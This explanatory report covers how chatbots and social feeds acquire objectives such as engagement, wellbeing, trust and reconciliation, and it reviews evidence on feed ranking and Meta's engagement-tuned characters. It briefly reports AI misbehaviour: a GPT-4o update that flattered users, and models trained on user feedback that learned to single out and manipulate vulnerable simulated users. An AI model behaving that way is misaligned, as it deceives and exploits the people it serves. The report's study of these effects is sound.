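# What conversational AI should be optimised for: engagement, wellbeing, trust and reconciliation

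## How a chatbot or a feed comes to have an objective

Engineers shape the behaviour of a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or of a social media feed, by choosing a measurable quantity and using an automatic procedure to adjust the system until that quantity is as large as possible. They don't write out the behaviour line by line. The quantity is called the system's objective function, or objective. A video site might choose minutes watched, and a chatbot developer might choose the ratings that people give to answers. People now take questions about their health, work and relationships to these products, and a system tuned to keep them talking may answer differently from one tuned to leave them better off. The objectives most worth comparing are engagement, the user's wellbeing, trust, and reconciliation between people in conflict. Of these, only engagement, meaning observed use of a product such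 as time spent or messages sent, is already a number.

Feeds, the older and simpler case, run on recommender systems, software that chooses and orders existing items for each user. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes the core of the ranking step as a weighted sum of predictions. The system estimates how likely a user is to like, comment on, share or linger over each post, multiplies each estimate by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.20, while a more provocative post with chances of 4% and 3% scores 0.34 and ranks higher. If a comment counts only 2, the order flips, because the first post scores 0.12 and the second 0.10. The weights are therefore the objective, and someone has to choose them. Platforms also add terms that have little to do with clicks. *Bonsai* (2025)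 lists content-quality classifiers and surveys that ask users whether an item was worth their time.

### Four places where an objective enters

In *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?*, Edwin Chen recalls looking for a better objective as an engineer at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Chen writes that any replacement had to be fast and easy to measure, because the company still needed something for its A/B tests, machine-learning objectives and OKRs ("objectives and key results", the targets technology firms use to judge their teams). A product can acquire a goal in any of these three places, and chatbots have added a fourth, the written specification.

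The reward used in training influences the model most directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour, much as weights do in a feed.

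A new version must then pass a test before launch. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experienced staff talk to the model, checks safety, and finishes with a small A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares what they do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Meta's social chat characters that typically gives 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one for a week. The two main results are engagement breadth, the average number of the test's periods in which a user engaged at all, and engagement depth, the average amount of use among those who did engage. A launch test is itself a form of optimisation, because if a company builds many versions and keeps the ones that raise usage, the product drifts towards higher usage even when no training reward includes it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*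 (2023) makes this point about recommenders, where repeated retraining and tuning on short-term metrics might favour long-term strategies that no engineer chose.

The metric a company uses to judge its product team can influence which changes people propose and which they drop, even though it never directly changes the model's parameters. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* presents weekly and daily active users as its growth figures.

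The written specification sets out how the model should behave. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, since 2024, and describes it in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic has a comparable constitution for its model, Claude. A specification can express aims that no metric captures, but it has no effect until somebody turns it into training data, rewards or tests. Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that outsiders cannot tell how much effort a developer puts into making a model follow its specification.

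The goals in these places can differ. An update to the GPT-4o model in April 2025 did well in its A/B test while flattering users in a way the Model Spec discouraged. Even a company with a single goal has trouble applying it in every place. Meta wanted engagement, but nobody can calculate how a small change to a model's parameters would alter next week's usage. Nie and colleagues therefore trained on proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of the thing actually wanted. They mainly used paid annotators' judgements of which of two replies was more engaging.

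### Training a chatbot from human preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This makes it good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions, so they next train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on comparisons because people struggle to write down what makes an answer good but can usually say which of two answers they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, and ChatGPT followed the same pattern. Leading models now go through many more rounds of training, including on mathematics and code problems whose answers a program can check, but learning from preferences still affects manner and tone the most.

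The first step is to collect comparisons. The model produces two responses to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this.

Developers then fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered so that it outputs a single number instead of text. The number has to explain the comparisons, and the standard link between the two is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, slightly simplified, it reads:

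$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $e$ is the constant 2.718…. Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story, and the reward model gives a warm reply a score of 2 and a blunt one a score of 1. The probability that a rater prefers the warm reply is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

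Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the rater chose. If the rater chose the warm reply, which the model had put at 73%, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose the blunt one, which the model had put at 27%, the loss is 1.31, and the procedure adjusts the scores more. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score responses that no human has seen.

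The last step is reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system by trial and reward. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the chatbot so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot under training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of training prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, so the first term is the average reward for the chatbot's own responses. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the chatbot has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over the chatbot's responses, of the logarithm of $\pi(y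 \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it was fitted on, and without the penalty the chatbot may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

The objective is maximised when the chatbot gives each response its original probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, so a smaller $\beta$ magnifies differences in reward. If the starting model was equally likely to write the warm and blunt replies, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained model writes the warm one 2.7 times as often as the blunt one. With $\beta = 0.1$ it writes the warm one about 22,000 times as often, so the blunt reply almost never appears, although more than a quarter of raters would have preferred it.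 Rafailov and colleagues used the same algebra to train a chatbot on this objective directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The question put to the raters determines what "better" means in these formulas. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were; other annotators could rank them by accuracy, or by whether they would help the user mend a quarrel, and the mathematics would not change. The formulas do limit the time span considered. In the standard set-up, as Lambert explains, $r(x,y)$ scores one response to one prompt, and the response does not affect the next prompt. A conversation's effects on someone over the following months count only if a person or a model can predict them from the text and include them in the score.

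The score is only a prediction of raters' judgements, which developers use as a proxy for what users want. Recommenders also optimise a proxy. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2026) models two functions separately: the utility a user actually gets from what appears on the screen, which is hidden, and the system's estimate of that utility from queries, inferred preferences and sparse feedback. Training can optimise only the estimate. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the danger in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This can happen in several ways, and how bad the result is depends partly on how much freedom the system has.

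### Selecting and generating

A recommender can show only what somebody has already made, so if no post would keep a particular user scrolling past midnight, the ranking cannot supply one. A chatbot can write something new. A feed choosing its top item from 1,000 posts has 1,000 options, whereas a 100-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{400}$ possible forms. Most are gibberish, but a great many are fluent, and training pushes the model towards those that score highest. The reply can also address a single person. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) identifies this as the main break with older recommenders, along with the rapport a system can build by responding in real time.

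In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) expect the loop between user and system to be tighter with an assistant than with a feed. A feed records clicks, but users can tell an assistant why a suggestion was unwelcome or what they are afraid of. The assistant can then reword its argument to meet the objection and, if memory is switched on, use what it learned in the next session. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about design and do not measure and compare the effects. They also note that the same abilities make for better advice.

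Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. A feed could do something similar only if suitable posts already existed. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in products. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless lists training on user feedback among the factors that could make AI-generated content more persuasive.

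This contrast between feeds and chatbots has limits. Feeds also change what gets made, because creators supply what ranks well. Chen recalls that when YouTube optimised for watch time, it got videos that were longer for the sake of being longer. But that change depends on many human creators adjusting their work, which changing a chatbot's replies does not require. The penalty term also keeps a chatbot close to the original model, so a reply that the original model would almost never have written becomes common only if it receives a very large reward.

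### The four targets

*In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2023) argues that an utterance's value depends on its purpose and who it is for, and that scientific discussion, democratic debate and creative exchange each have their own ideals. No single target obviously suits every conversation. Engagement, wellbeing, trust and reconciliation differ in whose interests they serve, over what period, and how much of them a developer can observe.

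Engagement most directly serves the company, which earns money from advertising and subscriptions. It also serves users to the extent that they return to what helps them, which is OpenAI's stated reason for tracking return visits. The measurement period is short, and one signal Meta tried was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Server logs record this behaviour for every user at almost no cost, which probably explains much of engagement's appeal as a measure.

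Wellbeing means how well a person's life goes for them over months or years, as distinct from how pleased they are at the moment. Usage logs don't record this, so a developer has to ask users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests asking people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month and, after they have changed, whether they approve of the change. Short-term measures are easier to get but less informative. Li and colleagues cite research that found, over the course of a week, momentary drops in loneliness after people used AI companions, but this doesn't show how the same people would be doing a year later.

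Trust is a sensible target only if it is calibrated, meaning that people rely on a system to the degree that it is reliable. If an assistant is nearly always right about history and often wrong about drug doses, a user with calibrated trust accepts the dates and checks the doses. This benefits the user in each decision and over the longer run as the system changes. A company, however, may gain from trust whether or not it is deserved. To measure calibration, a developer must know which answers were correct and then see whether people accepted those and rejected the others. Asking people how much they trust the system is far easier, but using their answers as the target would reward a confident tone as readily as a correct answer.

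Reconciliation is the repair of a relationship between people or groups in conflict. It serves at least two parties, but usually only one of them is in the conversation. Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted, and an assistant that keeps agreeing. The user might rate each reply highly, and nobody else can rate it. Repair can also take years. Researchers can survey hostility between political groups. *Bonsai* describes an experiment in which ranking antidemocratic posts lower reduced partisan animosity without making the feed worse to use. A related approach, bridging, favours content or responses that people on opposing sides both value, so it needs ratings from both sides. To learn whether two friends had made up after a quarrel, a developer would have to ask both of them months later whether they were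 on speaking terms, and one of them may never have used the product.

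## What attention-optimised feeds did to their users

Companies have ranked feeds by engagement for well over a decade, long enough for researchers to run large experiments on them and for juries and regulators to weigh in. In symbols, the weighted sum that orders a feed is

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{k} w_k\,\hat{y}_k(u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is a post, and $k$ runs over the kinds of engagement that the platform predicts. The prediction $\hat{y}_k(u,i)$ is a probability for a click, comment or share, and an expected number of seconds for watch time. Engineers set the weight $w_k$ for each kind of engagement. Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten such predictions, including whether the user would reply or stay on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). In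 the weights that Twitter published that spring, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

Suppose a feed has to choose between a friend's holiday photos and a clip mocking the other political party. With made-up weights and predictions, the sum works out like this:

| Signal | Weight | Holiday photos | Mocking clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20%, adds 0.20 | 6%, adds 0.06 |
| Comment | 8 | 2%, adds 0.16 | 6%, adds 0.48 |
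| Share | 10 | 0.5%, adds 0.05 | 3%, adds 0.30 |
| Seconds watched | 0.05 | 6 seconds, adds 0.30 | 15 seconds, adds 0.75 |
| Score | | 0.71 | 1.59 |

The clip scores more than twice as high as the photos, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. A furious comment adds as much to the score as a delighted one. If the platform could predict, on a scale from −1 to +1, whether the user would ask for more posts of this kind, it could add that prediction as a fifth term. With a weight of 1 and predictions of +0.5 for the photos and −0.4 for the clip, the totals become 1.21 and 1.19, which puts the photos slightly ahead. But platforms rarely observe such stated preferences, as Milli and colleagues note, so engagement still dominates the total.

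### What YouTube, Facebook and X chose to count

YouTube at first ranked videos largely by clicks. A click counted even if the viewer left after five seconds, so misleading titles and thumbnails did well. In 2012 the company switched to watch time. Three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, explained the method in a 2016 paper. Their ranking model weights each clicked video in its training data by the time the viewer spent on it, so the model's output approximates the expected watch time per showing. The switch made clickbait less profitable, but it also led to the padded videos that Chen remembers from working there.

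In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", above all exchanges with friends and family. He presented the change as good for users' wellbeing and said they would probably spend less time on Facebook. According to internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2021, the company was also responding to a decline in commenting and sharing. The new scheme gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a plain reshare, and thirty for a substantial comment, then scaled the points by how close the two people were.

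In the same documents, Facebook's data scientists wrote that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had pushed the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Staff proposed fixes, one of which was to stop giving extra weight to posts likely to set off long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health content in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change more widely if doing so would greatly reduce interaction. Facebook responded that divisions in society long predate its platform and that no ranking change could be their source.

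These documents are better evidence of what employees believed than of what the ranking caused, since a party that wanted to campaign negatively anyway had a reason to blame the algorithm. A later change to the weights is closer to a test. In 2017 Facebook counted an angry-face reaction as five likes, and it cut that weight in stages to zero by September 2020. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their overall activity did not drop.

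Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023, has said that the company aims to maximise "unregretted user-seconds", meaning time that users don't regret spending on it. In January 2025 he wrote that too much negativity was reaching users, which increased their time on X but not their unregretted time. The idea is sensible, but server logs record how long people spend on X, not whether they regret it, and Musk did not explain in his posts how X would tell the difference.

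### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023, a few months after Musk took over Twitter, Milli and colleagues put nearly that question to 806 Americans who used the site at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants read both sets in shuffled order. For each tweet, they described the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged whether it was hostile to the other side.

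The comparison with a chronological feed matters because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see anger under any ranking. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement but had not controlled for whom people followed. Similar doubts had weakened the claim that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers down "rabbit holes" to extremism. Later work found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

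Even compared with that baseline, the algorithm picked more hostile tweets. The differences are given in standard deviations, which measure a gap relative to how much tweets ordinarily vary; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Tweets the algorithm picked expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and among political tweets the gap was 0.75. Partisanship and hostility to the other side were each 0.24 higher. After reading the algorithm's political picks, people felt worse about their opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, rated the tweets.

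The algorithm's selection only partly matched what participants said they wanted. Overall, they slightly preferred its tweets to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the site. So people spent more time on a feed whose political tweets they liked less, and Musk's phrase is supposed to close that gap.

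Milli and colleagues also tested a remedy, keeping only the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the twenty or so collected for them. The selected tweets were happier and less angry, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without crowding out the other side. A platform could probably do more with its full stock of posts, since the study had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected by the engagement algorithm.

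The audit is limited because its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and because reading twenty tweets for a survey differs from scrolling past them. Participants' reactions to single tweets also don't show what their views were a month later.

One of the better-supported findings about feeds is still that ranking amplifies hostility. Milli and colleagues cite a separate audit of Twitter, which found that the algorithm selected more emotional content than a chronological feed did. Later data from X also fit this finding. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) captured feeds from several hundred American users in summer 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Posts in the ranked feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological one. News organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, political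 activists 27% more often and entertainment accounts about a fifth more often.

### Whether ranking changes political attitudes

It is harder to show that seeing such posts changes people. The largest attempt took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta on a series of experiments. In the best known, which Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, researchers recruited more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram and moved a random share of them from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, and more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not detectably change. Attitudes also did not detectably change in companion experiments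 that removed reshared posts from the feed or reduced posts from like-minded sources.

Other evidence also supports the sceptics. The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro showed in 2017 that polarisation in the United States had grown fastest among older people, the group least likely to use social media. If feeds were the main cause, one would expect faster growth among the groups more likely to use it.

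Critics of the Meta experiments have mostly questioned how widely the null result applies. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the experiment was not the usual one. The researchers also changed only individual users' feeds, leaving the rest of the platform alone. If ranking affects politics mainly by leading parties and publishers to post nastier material, as Facebook's staff feared, an experiment that randomises individual users cannot detect this effect, because both groups see the nastier posts.

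Gauthier and colleagues raise a third possibility, that switching an algorithm off does not undo what it did while it was on. They could run their experiment without X's cooperation because X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Among the roughly three quarters who had previously used the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed changed none of the political attitudes measured, as in the Meta study.

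Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, by contrast, those who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on current issues. Of those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations.

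The researchers think the asymmetry is explained by the accounts people chose to follow. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative accounts, especially those of activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and keeps seeing their posts. This explanation is plausible, but the people who had picked the chronological feed had made an unusual choice and may differ from other users in ways the survey missed. The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023, because its algorithm favoured conservative posts.

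Partisanship and affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters) did not change in either group. The experiment suggests that a feed can change people's views on current events, but it does not support the stronger claim that ranking makes partisans dislike one another more.

The best evidence for that claim comes from a narrower intervention. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, which *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved only the most hostile political posts in people's feeds. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their X feed to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts far down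 the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts that matched the user's own politics. The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to the feed for the first three days, and 1,256 people completed it.

Participants rated the opposing party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes at the recent rate, which makes a small shift sound large. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the warmer group. The final measurement came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. In short surveys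 inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, but these differences had gone by the final survey.

This result is compatible with the null findings from Meta and from Gauthier and colleagues. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. Removing nine tenths of the most hostile posts changes one thing by much more. The experiment doesn't measure what X's ranking had done to people, though, because the comparison was with a feed that X has never offered.

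The platform seems to have lost little engagement. Showing people fewer hostile posts did not significantly reduce how often they visited X, how long they spent there or how many posts they liked, although most of the differences were downward and a larger study might detect them. Flagged posts also drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. Political posts as a whole drew more than other posts, so an engagement ranking might promote hostile posts only because it promotes politics. If so, a platform could demote the most hostile posts without losing much engagement, which fits what Facebook saw when it stopped rewarding posts for angry-face reactions. Designers of bridging-based rankings and entrants in the later Prosocial Ranking Challenge have built on the same hope.

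Deactivation studies test what happens when people stop using a platform altogether. Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their views on political issues became 0.16 standard deviations less polarised, but they also knew less about the news, and their dislike of the other party did not clearly fall. A much larger study in 2020, with about 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram, found no significant effect on polarisation. Deactivating Facebook did reduce reported net votes for Trump, but Gauthier and colleagues note that the estimate missed the significance threshold set in advance. These studies don't isolate the effect of ranking, because people who leave Facebook also lose its groups, messages and friends' posts.

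### Use that people regret

Deactivation studies provide more evidence on wellbeing and regret, and researchers have since applied the same design to AI assistants. In the 2018 study, people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and reported being slightly happier and less anxious and depressed, an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations on a combined index. When they were free to return, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group over the following weeks. The six-week 2020 study found smaller improvements in emotional state, of 0.06 standard deviations for leaving Facebook and 0.04 for leaving Instagram. These effects are averages among adults who agreed to take part, and they are small compared with the usual gains from psychological treatment.

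The persistent drop in use suggests that some earlier scrolling had been habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song examined this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received an app that let them limit their own future screen time, and others were paid to cut down. Most people who had the app used the limits, although nobody paid them to, and people who had been paid to cut down were still using their phones less after the payments stopped. From these responses, the economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on social media. That figure depends on their model of habit and temptation, but they observed directly that many people will restrict their own use when given a tool for it.

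The standard reply is that users could leave. Even after four weeks off Facebook, many participants in the 2018 study wanted close to $100 to stay off it for another four. By that measure, they value the product highly.

Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 American university students in 2023 and found that, on average, TikTok users wanted $59 to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. The same users would have paid $28 to have all students at their university, themselves included, give it up together. Part of the value of being on TikTok seems to be avoiding being the only one who is not. The result concerns the product as a whole, and a better ranking would not by itself remove that pressure. Continued use is therefore a poor guide to whether people are glad that a product exists, and the same problem could arise for any chatbot that a whole class or office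 has adopted.

Nobody has cleanly measured how much of this regretted use comes from ranking. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X users to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, with no significant change in wellbeing. Autoplay and endless feeds may matter as much as ranking, and regulators have targeted all three together.

### Adolescents

The most serious accusation against feeds, that they have made teenagers mentally ill, also has the most contested evidence. Rates of depression among American adolescents began rising in the early 2010s, about when smartphones and social media became widespread. Two psychologists, Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, argue that these technologies largely caused the rise. Haugen's documents included a 2019 Instagram slide with the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure came from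 asking girls who had felt bad about their bodies how Instagram affected them. Meta replied that for eleven of the survey's twelve problems, including loneliness and sadness, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

A survey like this records what teenagers believe causes their feelings, and correlations across large samples have been weak. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski analysed three large datasets and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the literature in 2023 and concluded that it did not show that social media had changed adolescent health across the population. Neither finding rules out serious harm to a minority. If an app badly hurts one teenager in fifty and mildly helps many of the others, the average effect could be near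 zero.

Causal evidence about young people is scarcer. The large deactivation experiments and the experiments on X's feed enrolled adults. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied Facebook's college-by-college expansion in the US between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened by a little under 0.1 standard deviations when it arrived at their college. This is among the better studies linking a social network to depression in young people. However, Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so engagement ranking probably did not cause the harm. The researchers suspected that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with one another, which a chronological feed would also allow.

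### The cases in court and in Brussels

American courts have started ruling on whether social media harmed individual users before researchers have agreed on its effects across the population. Families, school districts and states have filed suits alleging that social media companies deliberately made their products addictive to children. More than 3,000 of these cases are grouped in a California state proceeding and more than 3,000 others in a federal one. Judges have picked a few from each as bellwethers, test cases meant to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

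Only one bellwether from the California proceeding has reached a verdict. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, liable for harming a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., and ordered them to pay $6 million. In June the judge rejected the companies' request to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta has appealed, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported in July that YouTube had also appealed.

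Since then the companies have mostly paid to avoid juries. In August, four states took Meta to federal trial in Oakland, alleging among other things that it had built its apps to keep minors hooked despite warnings from its own researchers (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). Within days Meta settled with 47 states, agreeing to pay about $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The federal judge has approved the deal. TikTok settled with Alabama in September for at least $100 million. Another bellwether case, over the claims of two teenagers, ended before trial on 2 November, when Snap became the last of four defendants to settle.

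These settlements leave causation open, since a settlement admits no liability and sets no precedent. The law professor Gregory Dickinson told Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, that the companies have decent defences because it is hard for a plaintiff to show that one specific feature harmed her. But he said they fear a massive verdict from an unsympathetic jury. The $17 billion is therefore a measure of legal risk. The verdict for K.G.M., if it survives the appeals, establishes only that a jury found her case convincing.

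The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates (Article 34) and take reasonable steps to reduce them (Article 35), so regulators do not have to prove that a feed made a particular person ill. In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the act through addictive design, including infinite scroll, which the Commission believes can put users into "autopilot mode". As Stokel-Walker reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), a fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. That would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion in sales that ByteDance reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the finding "categorically false" and promised to fight it. In July the Commission added preliminary findings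 on the protection of minors.

A further finding, on 6 November, concerns how TikTok's "For You" feed ranks videos. The more a user watches one kind of video, the more of it the feed supplies, and the Commission objects to this when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. In the Commission's view, TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these problems, but the company had neither analysed them properly nor put adequate safeguards in place. Martin reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) that officials described the case as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Isola points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) that other large platforms with similar feeds have the same duties under Articles 34 and 35. The November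 finding is still preliminary, and TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and contest it before any final decision.

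## Training chatbots on engagement signals

Some chatbot developers also optimise for engagement. The fullest public account of how a company does this comes from Meta, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind these characters, which they built by tuning Meta's Llama language models to be engaging. Meta tested seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more between August 2024 and March 2025.

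### Breadth and depth

The team judged each version by the engagement breadth and depth that it achieved in an A/B test. Breadth measures how regularly people used the product:

$$\text{breadth}_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i}\frac{k_i}{T}$$

Here $g$ is the group, either users who got the new model or users who kept the old one, and $n_g$ is its size. $T$ is the number of periods in the test, such as seven days, and $k_i$ is the number of periods in which user $i$ engaged. A user who chatted on three of the seven days contributes 3/7.

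Engagement depth measures how much people used the product if they used it at all:

$$\text{depth}_g=\frac{\sum_{i} S_i}{\sum_{i} A_i}$$

$S_i$ is user $i$'s total use over the week, such as the number of messages sent, and $A_i$ is 1 if that total is above zero. Meta's reported lift is the percentage by which the new model's group exceeds the old model's group on either measure.

Depth can be misleading on its own because people who stop using the product drop out of the average. Suppose that under the old model five people send 10 messages each and five send 50, for a depth of 30. If the five light users quit because of a new model and the others carry on as before, depth rises 67% to 50, although total messages fall from 300 to 250. Breadth would fall, revealing the loss of users. But breadth doesn't distinguish a day with one message from a day with 500, and depth gives the 500th message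 the same weight as the first.

### From user traffic to a new model

The team began work on each new version with conversations people had had with the previous one. Software filtered out those that failed privacy and safety checks and thinned out near-duplicates. The team capped each character at 3% of the sample and reserved at least 10% for opening turns, because it considered first impressions critical.

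Annotators then read a character's description and a conversation, and picked the more engaging of two possible replies. In some sessions they chatted with the character themselves. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies.

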